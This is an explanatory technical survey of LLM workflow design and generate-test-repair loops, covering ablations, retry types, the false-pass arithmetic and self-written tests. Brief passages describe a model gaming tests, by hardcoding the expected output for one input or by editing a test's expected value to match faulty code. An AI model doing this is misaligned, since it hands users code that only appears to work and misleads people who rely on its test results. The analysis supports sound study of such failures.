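Zhang and colleagues removed FlowSteer's main components one at a time:

| Version | MBPP | HumanEval | MATH |
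|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84.38 | 92.96 | 81.25 |
| Fixed graph, no designer | 60.94 | 83.59 | 70.31 |
| Workflow written in one go | 57.81 | 88.28 | 75.00 |
| No canvas feedback | 63.28 | 85.16 | 73.44 |
| No reinforcement learning | 64.06 | 89.06 | 71.81 |

On MBPP, each removal lowers the score by at least 20 points, to below the single call's 64.84. The four losses add up to about 91 points, although the full system gained only 19.5 points over the single call, so the components' contributions evidently aren't additive. Either the components work only in combination, or the reduced versions share some other weakness. The result for canvas feedback suggests that this design needs it, but AFlow reached nearly the same MBPP score without a canvas.

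Another test removes the reward for including a branch, loop or parallel structure, and the average over the twelve datasets falls from 72.37 to 64.21. The fixed graph averages 63.08, and choosing among ready-made templates averages 63.53. Zhang and colleagues point out that the version without this reward still beats both, but its lead over the fixed graph is only 1.1 points, well within sampling error. Most of FlowSteer's advantage over a fixed graph seems to depend on this hand-written training rule.

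### Stronger executors

A workflow might help a weak executor but not a strong one. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained the designer with GPT-OSS-120B as the executor, then froze the designer and switched executors. The scores below are averages over the twelve datasets. The last column shows the share of the executor's failure rate that FlowSteer eliminated.

| Executor | Single call | With FlowSteer | Gain | Failures removed |
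|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.25 | 72.37 | 14.1 | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.56 | 76.81 | 16.3 | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.42 | 80.60 | 14.2 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.93 | 82.63 | 9.7 | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.51 | 86.93 | 9.4 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.37 | 87.23 | 8.9 | 41% |

Stronger executors gain fewer points, mainly because they fail fewer problems to begin with, and the share of failures removed hardly changes. A designer trained with Claude Opus 4.5 as its executor did even better with that model, averaging 91.98.

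These results are reasonable evidence that the benefit extends to strong executors, at least up to the models of late 2025. They don't show whether the gain comes from the workflow's structure or just from the extra model calls, because the baseline is again the executor without a workflow. A strong model might use the same extra calls just as well in some simpler way.

### Whether each query needs its own workflow

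FlowSteer's average lead over AFlow suggests that designing a workflow for every query is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in January 2026, when they compared AFlow's best workflow for a whole benchmark with ScoreFlow, whose trained designer writes one for each query. They used Qwen-Plus, a larger model from Alibaba, as the executor.

| Benchmark | AFlow, one workflow | ScoreFlow, one per query |
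|---|---|---|
| DROP | 90.30 | 91.48 |
| HotpotQA | 77.57 | 76.85 |
| GSM8K | 96.58 | 97.79 |
| MATH | 82.92 | 84.35 |
| HumanEval | 99.24 | 98.91 |
| MBPP | 89.74 | 89.63 |

DROP and HotpotQA test question answering, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. ScoreFlow leads on three benchmarks, trails on three, and is ahead by 0.4 points on average. On this evidence, writing a separate workflow for each query improved scores very little.

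Wang and colleagues rely more on an argument about coverage. They ran AFlow's best five workflows on four of the benchmarks and counted a query as covered if any of the five answered it correctly. Coverage on MATH was 87.04 percent, above ScoreFlow's score of 84.35 percent. The two numbers aren't comparable, because coverage, like pass@5, allows five tries, while ScoreFlow submits a single answer. Even with five tries, coverage on GSM8K was lower than ScoreFlow's score.

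The coverage figures are more useful for judging whether different workflows solve different problems. Wang and colleagues also ran AFlow's single best workflow five times. On MATH, those runs averaged 82.81 percent and covered 83.39 percent, so the same workflow nearly always failed on the same problems. The five different workflows averaged less, 79.84 percent, but covered 87.04 percent. Some variety in structure seems to help solve additional problems, but a system can benefit only if it has a way to pick the right answer.

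SCALE, another search method from the same study, shows how hard it is to judge a workflow without running it. It begins with a few rounds of AFlow's search. The designer, Qwen3-8B, then reads each new workflow and predicts its score, and SCALE corrects the prediction by running the workflow on 1 to 3 percent of the validation queries. SCALE scored 0.61 points lower than AFlow on average and used 54 to 83 percent fewer tokens for the search.

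The uncorrected predictions were nearly useless for ranking workflows, with a correlation of 0.05 with the real scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Including the small trial runs raised the correlation to 0.52. A search on MBPP that relied on the uncorrected predictions still found a workflow scoring 90.62, slightly better than AFlow's. On MATH, the same approach reached only 76.33, compared with AFlow's 82.92. This may be because many workflows are about equally good for short Python tasks, while the choice matters more for competition mathematics.

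These results don't directly contradict FlowSteer's, because ScoreFlow gets no feedback while designing a workflow. Qwen-Plus also left less room for improvement than GPT-4o-mini. AFlow's workflow scored 82.92 on MATH with Qwen-Plus and 70.31 with GPT-4o-mini, though on different samples.

### Whether rewording a task changes the workflow

A designer that fits the workflow to the query should ideally respond to the task, not its phrasing. For example, "Return the second-largest distinct value" and "find the runner-up among the different numbers" call for the same program. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RobustFlow* with 1,255 tasks from six benchmarks. They wrote five variants of each task: a paraphrase, a version with additional compatible requirements, and three versions with light, moderate or heavy noise. The noise replaced, inserted, deleted or swapped words but left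 critical parts of the task unchanged.

Their measure compares the workflow for each variant with the workflow for the original task. It first matches steps that have similar descriptions. It then gives one score for how many steps appear in the same order and another for how many dependencies between steps are preserved. Both scores range from 0 to 1. The table gives the averages that Xu and colleagues report over ten runs, with the model's temperature set to zero.

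| Change to the task | AFlow | ScoreFlow | RobustFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Added requirements | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrase | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Light noise | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Moderate noise | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Heavy noise | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

Rewording changes the workflow, but much of the inconsistency occurs even when the wording stays the same. ScoreFlow scores only 0.81 with identical wording and 0.73 with a paraphrase.

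AFlow's numbers are harder to interpret. It normally searches once per benchmark, so rewording one query wouldn't affect the finished workflow. Xu and colleagues report that AFlow uses 50,316 tokens per query for generation, which suggests that they ran its search for individual queries. Its score also rises under heavy noise, which they attribute to AFlow falling back on a generic workflow, and a designer that ignored the query completely would score very well on this measure.

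RobustFlow, the system that Xu and colleagues propose, trains a designer to give all variants of a task the same workflow. It is much more consistent, but the most consistent version did not solve the most tasks in their MBPP experiments. That version scored 0.88 and 0.85 on the two consistency measures and solved 81.90 percent of the tasks. A version trained instead to prefer high-scoring workflows scored only 0.49 and 0.53 on consistency but solved 86.82 percent. This fits the finding that different workflows can solve the same short Python problems. Inconsistency is still a nuisance for anyone who has to inspect or debug the workflows.

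### Workflows that call real tools

The benchmarks discussed so far need little beyond a model and a Python interpreter. *FlowScout* tests workflows on queries about finance, sports, travel and weather from ToolBench, which requires calls to remote services. GPT-4o designed the workflows and GPT-4o-mini executed them. The final test used 612 queries that were not used in the search.

The baselines included AFlow and ReAct, a common agent design in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, with no fixed workflow. A judging model rated each final answer from 0 to 1. FlowScout averaged 0.738, ReAct 0.627 and AFlow 0.617. FlowScout's tool calls also matched the reference records more closely, scoring 0.752 compared with 0.390 for ReAct.

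AFlow's workflows contained no tool calls in this experiment, so FlowScout's lead over AFlow reflects both better composition and access to the services. ReAct could also call tools, which makes it a fairer comparison in that respect. But FlowScout had learned from hundreds of example records in each of the larger domains, and ReAct didn't use them. The tool-call score also requires the same tools and arguments as the reference, so it can penalise a system that reaches a good answer using different ones.

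The evidence for composition is clearer in repeated runs. Over ten runs on 50 queries per domain, the relative variation in FlowScout's answer scores was 62 percent lower than ReAct's and 28 percent lower than AFlow's. A fixed structure leaves fewer choices to the model on each run. However, FlowScout's runtime cost was at least 24 percent higher than either baseline's.

The available operators also limit how well a composed workflow can perform. Zhao and colleagues report that A²Flow, which uses extracted operators, improved on earlier systems by an average of 2.4 percent on general benchmarks and 19.3 percent on embodied ones, in which a model acts in a simulated environment. The earlier systems' hand-written operators were presumably a poor fit for the embodied benchmarks. A²Flow's operator memory may also account for part of the improvement.

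### The same steps in one conversation

A stricter baseline for a composed workflow would be one strong model that plans, writes, tests and revises in a single conversation. It would have the full history in context, so no information would be lost between operators, and it could skip steps that a problem didn't need. But it might stop too early, or favor its first idea when reviewing its own work. A composed workflow can give a separate operator a clean prompt and use a fixed rule to require a test.

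The closest comparison in FlowSteer is with Workflow-R1, which keeps operator calls and their results in one running history. In Zhang and colleagues' reproduction, Workflow-R1 scored 76.56 on MBPP and 82.03 on HumanEval, compared with FlowSteer's 84.38 and 92.96. Workflow-R1's average was 4.8 points lower on the six datasets used in training and 10.3 points lower on the other six. These results favour FlowSteer's explicit graph over a running history, although FlowSteer's developers ran the comparison.

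ReAct scored lower than FlowScout but slightly higher on average than AFlow, because a flexible conversation with tools can outperform a composed workflow without them. Neither comparison tested a strong model working in one conversation with the same list of steps, tests and token budget as the workflow. The scores are therefore stronger evidence that particular systems work well than that splitting the work among operators helps.

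They provide even less evidence about Test and Revise. Removing FlowSteer's checking operators caused one of the largest drops in that experiment, but Test was removed along with Review and Verify, so the drop can't be attributed to Test alone. FlowSteer's Test also repairs programs as well as checking them, so removing it eliminates both functions. A workflow could benefit from Test rejecting bad programs even if Revise never fixed one.

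## How a failed test leads to another attempt

When a test fails, a workflow can send the work back for another try. In the `second_largest` example, Test found that the function returned 5 instead of 2, and Revise corrected it in one round. A repair loop repeats those steps until the program passes or the loop reaches a limit:

```
attempt = generate(task)
result  = run_visible_tests(attempt)
best    = attempt
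repairs = 0

while some test fails and repairs < budget:
    report  = build_report(result)
    attempt = revise(task, attempt, report)
    result  = run_visible_tests(attempt)
    repairs = repairs + 1
    if attempt passes more tests than best:
        best = attempt

if best passes every test:
    return best
otherwise:
    apply the limit rule
```

With a repair budget of 3, the loop can produce four programs: the original and three revisions. It tests all of them, including the last. The short AFlow workflow described earlier leaves out that final test, so it returns its one repaired program untested. A budget can also be an amount of money, time or tokens.

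### Choices inside the loop

The designer has to choose what the loop carries from one round to the next. The `revise` call above receives the task, the latest attempt and the latest report. It could also receive every earlier attempt and report, which might stop the model from trying the same failed correction twice. But a longer history takes more compute to process on every call, and it can eventually exceed the model's input limit.

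*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and finds both approaches. Mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal agent, keeps its whole history and crashes if that history exceeds the model's limit. Prometheus, which tries to resolve software issues, clears selected message histories when it retries. Any information about the failure that the next attempt requires must then come from elsewhere in Prometheus's stored data.

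The failure report can be a bare count, such as "1 of 2 tests passed", or the full error output. *LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) gives the model each failing test and its stack trace (the list of function calls that led to the error). *From Failing to Passing* (Akli, Akli and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of passes and failures plus the input and output of the first failing test.

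A detailed failure report gives the model more information, but it also makes it easier to pass the test without fixing the fault. If the report includes the expected value for `[5, 5, 2]`, the model could add a line that returns 2 for exactly that list.

Reports can also be confusing. In the programming-contest log from *FlowSteer*, one line seems to mean that four of five tests failed, but according to the next line, four of five passed. The report also includes a diagnosis of an off-by-one error. This diagnosis is an interpretation, but the model may give it as much weight as the test result.

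Keeping the best attempt protects against repairs that make the program worse. If the first program passes four of five tests and its revision passes two, `best` still holds the first, but the loop above continues from the latest attempt. A designer could make it revise the best one instead, although a program that passes four tests may be built on the wrong idea and be harder to correct than one that passes two.

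For a short function, the loop only has to store some text. In a repository, an attempt can include edits to many files, and the loop must be able to restore those files to an earlier state. Rombaut describes three ways to do this. Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, records the state of the files in a separate version history after every tool call. Moatless Tools keeps its edits in memory instead of writing them to disk. DARS-Agent resets its environment and replays all the earlier actions, which gets slower as the number of actions grows.

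Finally, the designer must decide what the loop does when the budget runs out. Returning the best attempt makes sense on a benchmark, where a wrong answer scores no worse than a missing one. A user would also want to know which tests still fail, and if a faulty program could do damage, the loop should report failure and return no program. Another option is to discard the plan and make a new one.

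The loop can also hand the problem to a person. In Aider, a coding assistant for the terminal, the user starts every cycle of edits, so control returns to the user when the automatic repairs end. LLMLOOP, built by Ravi and colleagues, instead moves on to the next kind of check when it reaches its limit on test repairs, even though the program still fails.

### Loops in a graph without cycles

*FlowSteer* defines a workflow graph as acyclic, so it can't contain an arrow from Revise back to Test, which would create a cycle. There are two standard ways to support a repair loop while keeping the graph acyclic.

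One way to represent a repair loop is to put the whole loop inside a compound node. The graph then has a single operator that receives a program and returns a program, though it may test and revise several times internally. This keeps the graph small, but a person looking at it can't see how many repairs took place.

The other is to unroll the loop into copies. With a budget of two repairs, the copies form this chain:

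```
Test 1 -> Revise 1 -> Test 2 -> Revise 2 -> Test 3 -> Format
```

Test 1 and Test 2 each also have an arrow straight to Format, which the workflow follows if the program passes. Each copy of Revise can have its own prompt, and the trace shows exactly where the run ended, but a budget of 20 requires 20 copies.

*FlowSteer* uses both methods. Its Test operator automatically starts a revision when a test fails, so it is already a compound node. The designer can also choose a "loop" action that adds a repeated block, with a test or a model's verdict as the stopping condition. In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues no longer require workflows to be acyclic and describe them as directed graphs with loops, but none of their four printed examples uses the loop action.

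The programming-contest example unrolls the loop into two copies of "if Test fails, run Programmer". The designer adds each copy only after a failure, so the number of copies depends on the failures during construction.

The tests in the resulting graph are poorly placed. The first branch begins by testing the original program again, although nothing has changed since it failed. The second branch tests the first repair. No Test node follows the second repair, which is the program the workflow returns. According to the log, this program passed, so the canvas evidently tested it, but that test is missing from the finished graph.

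Some frameworks allow cycles. Prometheus, for example, is a graph with arrows that lead back to earlier nodes, and a cap on the number of steps guarantees that it stops.

### Three things called a retry

Papers and program settings use the word "retry" for three different operations:

| Operation | What the new call receives | What it can put right |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated call | The same input as the call that crashed | A timeout, a lost connection or an unreadable reply |
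| Fresh attempt | The original task alone | An unlucky answer |
| Repair attempt | The task, the failed attempt and a failure report | A fault that the report helps to locate |

AutoCodeRover, another of the agents in Rombaut's study, uses a second model call to turn a plain-language choice of search tool into a structured command, and allows five retries if the conversion fails. These retries don't depend on whether the program is correct, so counting them as repair attempts would greatly overstate how often the agent corrects its code.

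By default, Agentless generates 20 candidate patches for an issue, each independently from the same context, and chooses one by majority vote. Rombaut contrasts this with six agents, including OpenHands and Codex CLI, that continue a single attempt and adjust it after each result. SWE-agent can combine the two approaches by making several complete attempts, each with its own corrections, and using a reviewer model to choose among them.

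A fresh attempt is useful only if it can differ from the last one. At temperature zero, a model given the same prompt tends to write nearly the same program again. A loop that starts afresh therefore needs a higher temperature, a changed prompt or another model. SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover can switch models between attempts. LLMLOOP, which makes repair attempts, starts at temperature zero by default and raises it by 0.1 in successive runs while errors persist.

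### Repairing the code, the plan or the task description

The mistake in `second_largest` began in the plan, which was to return the next-to-last element of the sorted list. The loop repaired the code, but Revise left the plan unchanged, so a later operator that reused the plan could have reintroduced the mistake.

In LPW, a programming workflow from 2024, the model writes a plan and then follows its steps to work through the visible tests by hand before writing any code. For `[5, 5, 2]`, the plan above gives 5 instead of the expected 2, so the model can correct the plan at this stage. If the program fails later, the worked example shows what each step should have produced, and the model can look for where the code departs from it.

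This check catches a mistaken plan early, but it depends on the model following its own plan accurately. If the model works through the plan by hand as if there were no duplicates, a faulty plan will pass.

A loop can also repair the task description. Akli and colleagues argue that some programs fail because the wording leads the model to misread a task it could otherwise solve. In their system, DualFix, another model rewrites the description, and the original model writes a new program from the result. For `second_largest`, the rewritten description might specify "the second-largest distinct value (repeated values count once)".

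DualFix first rewrites the description using the failure report. If the new program also fails, DualFix returns to the original description and applies a fixed set of rewriting rules that don't use the error. One rule puts mathematical notation into words, so "1 ≤ n ≤ 10^5" becomes "n is at least 1 and at most 100000". The rules may clarify or rearrange the text but must not add facts or change its meaning.

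Akli and colleagues found the rules through an evolutionary search. They began with six handwritten rules, and a model edited, deleted or merged rules over ten generations. The search kept a rule set made by editing or deleting a rule only if it solved at least one more problem than its parent on a fresh batch of 40.

DualFix is hard to place in the table of retries because the generator never receives its failed program. The first stage passes on information about the failure through the description. The second stage is close to a fresh attempt, but with the task reworded.

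The comparison method, Self-Fix, is an ordinary repair attempt in which the model receives the problem, its own failed code and the error, and writes one corrected program. Akli and colleagues took 300 problems each from APPS and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, and applied every method only to problems the model had failed at first. The table shows how many failures each method turned into passes.

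| Model and benchmark | Initial failures | Self-Fix | Error-based rewrite | Rule-based rewrite | DualFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, LiveCodeBench | 194 | 9 | 27 | 23 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, APPS | 268 | 6 | 13 | 22 | 31 |
| Codestral-22B, LiveCodeBench | 190 | 15 | 20 | 41 | 49 |
| Codestral-22B, APPS | 253 | 15 | 24 | 35 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, LiveCodeBench | 72 | 20 | 21 | 26 | 32 |
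| Claude Haiku 4.5, APPS | 108 | 22 | 15 | 30 | 33 |

This approach fixes roughly three to five times as many failures as Self-Fix with the two smaller models, but only about 1.5 times as many with Claude Haiku 4.5. Akli and colleagues report the three-to-five range for all settings. Haiku was much better at ordinary repair, fixing 20 to 28 percent of its failures, compared with 2 to 8 percent for the others.

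Self-Fix also writes only one new program, while DualFix can write two and uses an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, to rewrite the descriptions. The same tests appear to decide whether DualFix needs its second program and to score the result, so DualFix benefits from a second try in a way that a user with only a few visible tests might not.

It is fairer to compare Self-Fix with the rule-based rewrite alone, since each produces one new program. The rule-based rewrite still scores higher in all six rows, by 26 to 20 and 30 to 22 for Haiku. This is decent evidence that it is sometimes better to change the description.

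It is less clear why the rules help. All the models ran at a temperature of zero, and even a harmless change of wording might make a model write a different program. Akli and colleagues did not test neutral paraphrases or fresh attempts at a higher temperature. When they ran the search once without the handwritten rules, the rules it produced failed to generalise to the test problems, which suggests that the content of the rules matters to some extent.

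Akli and colleagues also conclude that rewriting by rule and repairing from errors fix largely different problems. The size of that difference is uncertain, because their counts for the overlap between DualFix and Self-Fix don't add up to the totals above in three of the four settings with the smaller models.

### From Self-Debugging to LLMLOOP

Many later repair loops follow the pattern of two methods from 2023. Self-Debugging repairs a model's code over several rounds using execution traces, which record what a program did as it ran. For the faulty `second_largest`, a trace would show that sorting produced `[2, 5, 5]` and that the function then picked the middle element, the first of the two 5s.

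Reflexion has the model describe what went wrong and keeps these reflections in memory for later attempts. After the same failure, a reflection might read, "I ignored the word 'distinct'. Check for repeated values." Reflexion calls this method verbal reinforcement learning because the agent learns from the outcome through text, without changing the model.

A trace applies only to one program, whereas a reflection can still be useful after the model has discarded that program. But a reflection is the model's own guess, and a wrong guess can mislead every later attempt.

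LLMLOOP uses test results as one of several kinds of feedback. It works on Java programs and runs five loops, with a limit of five retries in the experiments.

The first loop handles compilation errors, because Java code has to compile before it can run. If the code doesn't compile, the model receives the location and type of each error. This loop runs again whenever a later loop changes the code.

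The second loop is a standard test-driven repair loop. It runs the tests supplied with the task and returns the failing ones with their stack traces. LLMLOOP assumes that these tests are correct, so the model may change only the program.

The third loop uses static analysis, which looks for flaws in the code without running it. The tool PMD reports problems such as unused variables and empty error handlers, and the model tries to fix them. Ravi and colleagues describe recompiling the program after these changes but don't mention rerunning the supplied tests at this point, so the changes could in principle undo an earlier repair.

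The fourth loop creates new tests, and who writes them affects what the loop can reveal. If a model writes a test and the program fails it, the model may change the program, the test or both. For example, if the test expects 2 for `[5, 5, 2]` and the program returns 5, the model can make the test pass by correcting the program or by changing the expected value to 5.

The alternative, EvoSuite, generates tests from the program's existing behaviour. Given the faulty `second_largest`, it would record 5 as the expected result, so its tests can't expose the fault. They are useful later for detecting edits that change the program's behaviour.

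The fifth loop improves the generated tests through mutation analysis. A tool makes slightly changed copies of the program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. If all the tests pass on a mutant, they are too weak to detect the change, and the model receives a description of the surviving mutant. For example, removing `set` from the corrected `second_largest` would create a mutant. The test on `[4, 1, 3]` would still pass, but the one on `[5, 5, 2]` would fail.

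Ravi and colleagues tested LLMLOOP with GPT-4o-mini on the 164 Java problems of HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages. They scored the programs with hidden tests after each stage. The table gives the number of problems solved, averaged over ten runs.

| After this stage | Problems solved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 117.5 | |
| Loop 1, compilation | 125.3 | 7.8 |
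| Loop 2, supplied tests | 130.4 | 5.1 |
| Loop 3, static analysis | 130.5 | 0.1 |
| Loops 4 and 5, tests from the model | 132.5 | 2.0 |
| Loops 4 and 5, tests from EvoSuite | 132.6 | 0.1 |

About half of the total gain came from getting programs to compile, and another third came from the supplied tests. Python has no equivalent compilation step, so the gain from compilation may not carry over to the Python benchmarks that most studies use. Static analysis made almost no difference, which makes sense because issues such as unused variables rarely make an answer wrong.

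The overall improvement, from 71.65 to 80.85 percent, is a comparison with a single call, although LLMLOOP can make many. Ravi and colleagues also report a pass@10 of 76.22 percent for the single call, which is still below LLMLOOP's pass@1. Repair therefore seems at first to work better than even ten fresh attempts.

LLMLOOP's gain may not come entirely from the failure reports. Its default temperature is zero, and if the single calls also used that setting, the ten runs would have been very similar, which fits the small rise from 71.65 to 76.22 percent. LLMLOOP also raises its temperature when errors persist, so some of its gain may come from added variety.

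### Test-repair loops in 13 coding agents

Working coding agents rarely use a repair loop on its own. Rombaut identifies five basic loops, or "loop primitives", in the 13 agents:

- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- Generate-test-repair, the loop that this section describes.
- Plan-execute, in which the agent makes a plan and then carries it out.
- Multi-attempt retry, in which the agent makes several complete attempts at the task.
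- Tree search, in which the agent explores alternative actions from the same point.

Eleven of the agents combine more than one of these loops. The two exceptions are Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of stages, and mini-swe-agent, which uses only ReAct. The loops can be easy to combine. In Moatless Tools, for example, the same single-step code works inside either a simple ReAct loop or a tree search.

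Aider has one of the clearest test-repair loops. Its model can't call tools, so after the model edits the code, Aider runs a linter, which checks for common errors, and then the tests. If either fails, Aider sends the error output back to the model and repeats the process, up to a limit called `max_reflections`. This is the only part of Aider where the model works for several turns without input from the user.

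Prometheus organizes its repair loop as a graph, with separate nodes for reproducing the bug, editing the code and verifying the fix. Predefined rules determine which node comes next, for example based on whether Prometheus reproduced the bug. Within a node, the model chooses its own actions but has only the tools for that job. The verification node has only a tool for running commands and no dedicated editing tool, although a command could still change a file.

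Prometheus limits the part that handles a bug to 30 steps through its graph, and the part that reproduces the bug to 150. When Prometheus generates several candidate patches, these limits can rise to hundreds. A single repair attempt takes several steps, so a limit of 30 allows far fewer than 30 attempts.

In both systems, ordinary software runs the check automatically, whereas a plain ReAct agent runs it only if the model outputs that action.

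Rombaut's study describes how the agents work but doesn't measure how well they perform, so a design's popularity is weak evidence that it works. The study also leaves out closed agents such as Claude Code. Rombaut did the analysis alone with the help of AI coding tools, then checked 296 claims against the source code. He confirmed 267, corrected 19 and found that the other 10 were minor simplifications, so the descriptions are fairly dependable for the versions studied.

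### Five premises behind the loop

The case for repair loops depends on five premises:

1. Tests tell right answers from wrong ones. The loop stops at the first program that passes, so a false pass ends the work just as a correct answer does.
2. The failure report is useful to the model. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the error and its own code in front of it and repaired only 6 of its 268 failures on APPS, so this can't be taken for granted.
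3. A repair attempt is no worse than a fresh attempt at the same cost. Showing the model its failed program may help it find the fault, or may cause anchoring, where it writes nearly the same program again. Neither Ravi and colleagues nor Akli and colleagues compared repair with an equal number of properly varied fresh attempts.
4. Further attempts keep paying. A limit of five retries or 30 steps is a designer's choice, and the success of a first repair doesn't mean that a fifth is worth its cost.
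5. Gains on small tasks carry over to real work. The problems in HumanEval-X ask for short functions and come with example tests. A bug report in a large repository may come with no test for the bug at all, and the agent then has to find the relevant code and write a test before a repair loop can start.

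## What a passing test proves

A passing test directly shows only that the program returned the expected value for one input. It doesn't show what the program does with other inputs, or whether the expected value was correct. The case for repair loops, however, starts from the premise that tests distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The repaired `second_largest` was a false pass because it passed both visible tests but would fail a hidden one on `[7, 7]`. Another repair could fix that, but the result might still not be what the user asked for. Suppose the user wanted the function in a shared module that other programs import, and the model wrote it in the test file instead. Any test that calls it there, visible or hidden, would pass, but the module would still lack the function.

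A faulty test can cause the opposite of a false pass by rejecting a correct program. Suppose somebody misreads the task and writes `assert second_largest([5, 5, 2]) == 5`. The correct function returns 2 and fails, so the loop sends it to Revise with a report that gives 5 as the expected value. The easiest way to make the test pass is to remove `set`, which brings back the original bug.

### Retrying until something passes

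Consider a loop that makes fresh attempts until one passes. Each attempt is correct with probability $p$, and a wrong attempt passes with probability $f$. Assume for now that the attempts are independent and that correct code always passes. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- The attempt is correct and the loop accepts it, with probability $p$.
- The attempt is wrong and the loop accepts it, with probability $(1-p)f$.
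- The attempt is wrong and the loop rejects it, with probability $(1-p)(1-f)$.

After a rejection, the loop starts again in exactly the same position, so earlier rejections don't affect the quality of the answer it finally accepts. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If $f = 0.1$, the tests catch nine wrong programs out of ten. When the model is right 30 percent of the time, 81 percent of accepted answers are correct. When it is right 5 percent of the time, only 34 percent are. The tests are the same in both cases, but a passing answer is much less likely to be correct when the model rarely gets such tasks right.

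| Attempts that are correct | Attempts allowed | Correct answer | False pass | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 30% | 7% | 63% |
| 30% | Unlimited | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| 5% | 1 | 5% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| 5% | Unlimited | 34% | 66% | 0% |

With unlimited retries, the weak model solves 34 percent of the tasks instead of 5 percent. But most of the tasks that used to end in a reported failure now end in a false pass. Although this change doesn't lower the benchmark score, it makes the results worse for a user who would rather have no program than a faulty one.

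The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so retrying produces more accepted answers of the same average quality. Only a better model or stricter tests can improve that quality. When $f = 0$, as with a proof checker, every accepted answer is correct, and the only downside of retrying is the extra compute.

### When the assumptions fail

Correct programs sometimes fail the tests. If a correct program passes with probability $c$, the share of passing programs that are correct is $cp / (cp + (1-p)f)$, where $p$ is the probability that a program is correct and $f$ is the probability that a wrong program passes. With $p = 0.3$ and $f = 0.1$, this share falls from 81 percent when every correct program passes to 68 percent when only half do. A wrong expected value in the tests can cause every correct program for that task to fail, in which case any program the loop accepts is wrong.

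The attempts aren't quite independent either, because tasks differ in difficulty and a rejection suggests that the task is hard. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) models this with two kinds of task. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on HumanEval, it puts 58 percent of tasks in an easy group, where an attempt is correct 87 percent of the time, and 42 percent in a hard group, where an attempt is correct 13 percent of the time. A wrong attempt passes 25 percent of the time.

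With these figures, an answer that passes on the first attempt is correct 84 percent of the time. The share falls to 58 percent for answers that pass on the second attempt and 42 percent for those that pass on the third. It falls even though the model and the tests stay the same, because a task that reaches a third attempt is almost certainly hard, and most of the programs that pass on hard tasks are wrong.

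Repair attempts fit the formula even less well, because the model sees the failed program and the report. $p$ rises if the report helps the model find the fault, and $f$ rises if the model uses the report to write code for that one input. The formula doesn't show which effect is larger.

### False passes on HumanEval and MBPP

Stroebl and colleagues also measured false passes directly. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used the original tests as the visible tests, then checked every program that passed against the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

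Among the programs that passed, the share of false passes was larger for weaker models, as the formula predicts. For several of these models, even unlimited retries would not raise the share of correct answers to what GPT-4o achieves in a single attempt. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. When false passes were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free compute.

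Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the false passes. Some had logical errors, some missed an edge case such as an empty list, and some were too slow on large inputs. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

None of this is deliberate, and not all of it is clearly the model's fault. Descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP are often vague about edge cases, so some of these programs arguably do what the task asks. The larger test sets also have faults. Stroebl and colleagues had to drop 28 MBPP+ tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, regardless of which model wrote it. The main cause was a bug in the code that compares large numbers.

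### Tests written by the same model

Many real tasks come without tests, and the obvious substitute is to have the model write them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank the checks that self-improving systems use, from formal verifiers as the strongest to a model's assessment of its own work as the weakest. Tests written by the model share features of both, because real software runs the program but the expected values come from the same model that may have misunderstood the task.

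Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, compared repair using correct, ready-made tests with repair using ten tests that the model first wrote from the task description. They used four models from 2024, all at temperature zero. The failure report contained the failing input, the expected value and the actual value. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after two rounds of repair.

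| Model | Benchmark | First program | Ready-made tests | Model's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval+ | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HumanEval+ | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | HumanEval+ | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HumanEval+ | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | MBPP+ | 76.5 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MBPP+ | 77.0 | 86.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | MBPP+ | 71.2 | 78.6 | 63.8 |
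| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | MBPP+ | 70.6 | 74.3 | 69.0 |

The repair loop helped in all eight cases when it used ready-made tests, but in none when it used tests the models wrote themselves, and in seven of those it made the programs worse. The gain from ready-made tests may be somewhat overstated, since they probably overlap with the tests used for the final score, but that overlap can't explain the losses with the models' own tests.

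The self-written tests were not especially bad one by one. On HumanEval, about 90 percent of GPT-4o's expected values were correct. But a single wrong value is enough to reject a correct program, and only 59 percent of GPT-4o's test suites were free of them. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the figure was 45 percent. (If errors struck at random, ten tests that are each 90 percent reliable would all be correct only about a third of the time, so the errors evidently cluster on certain problems.)

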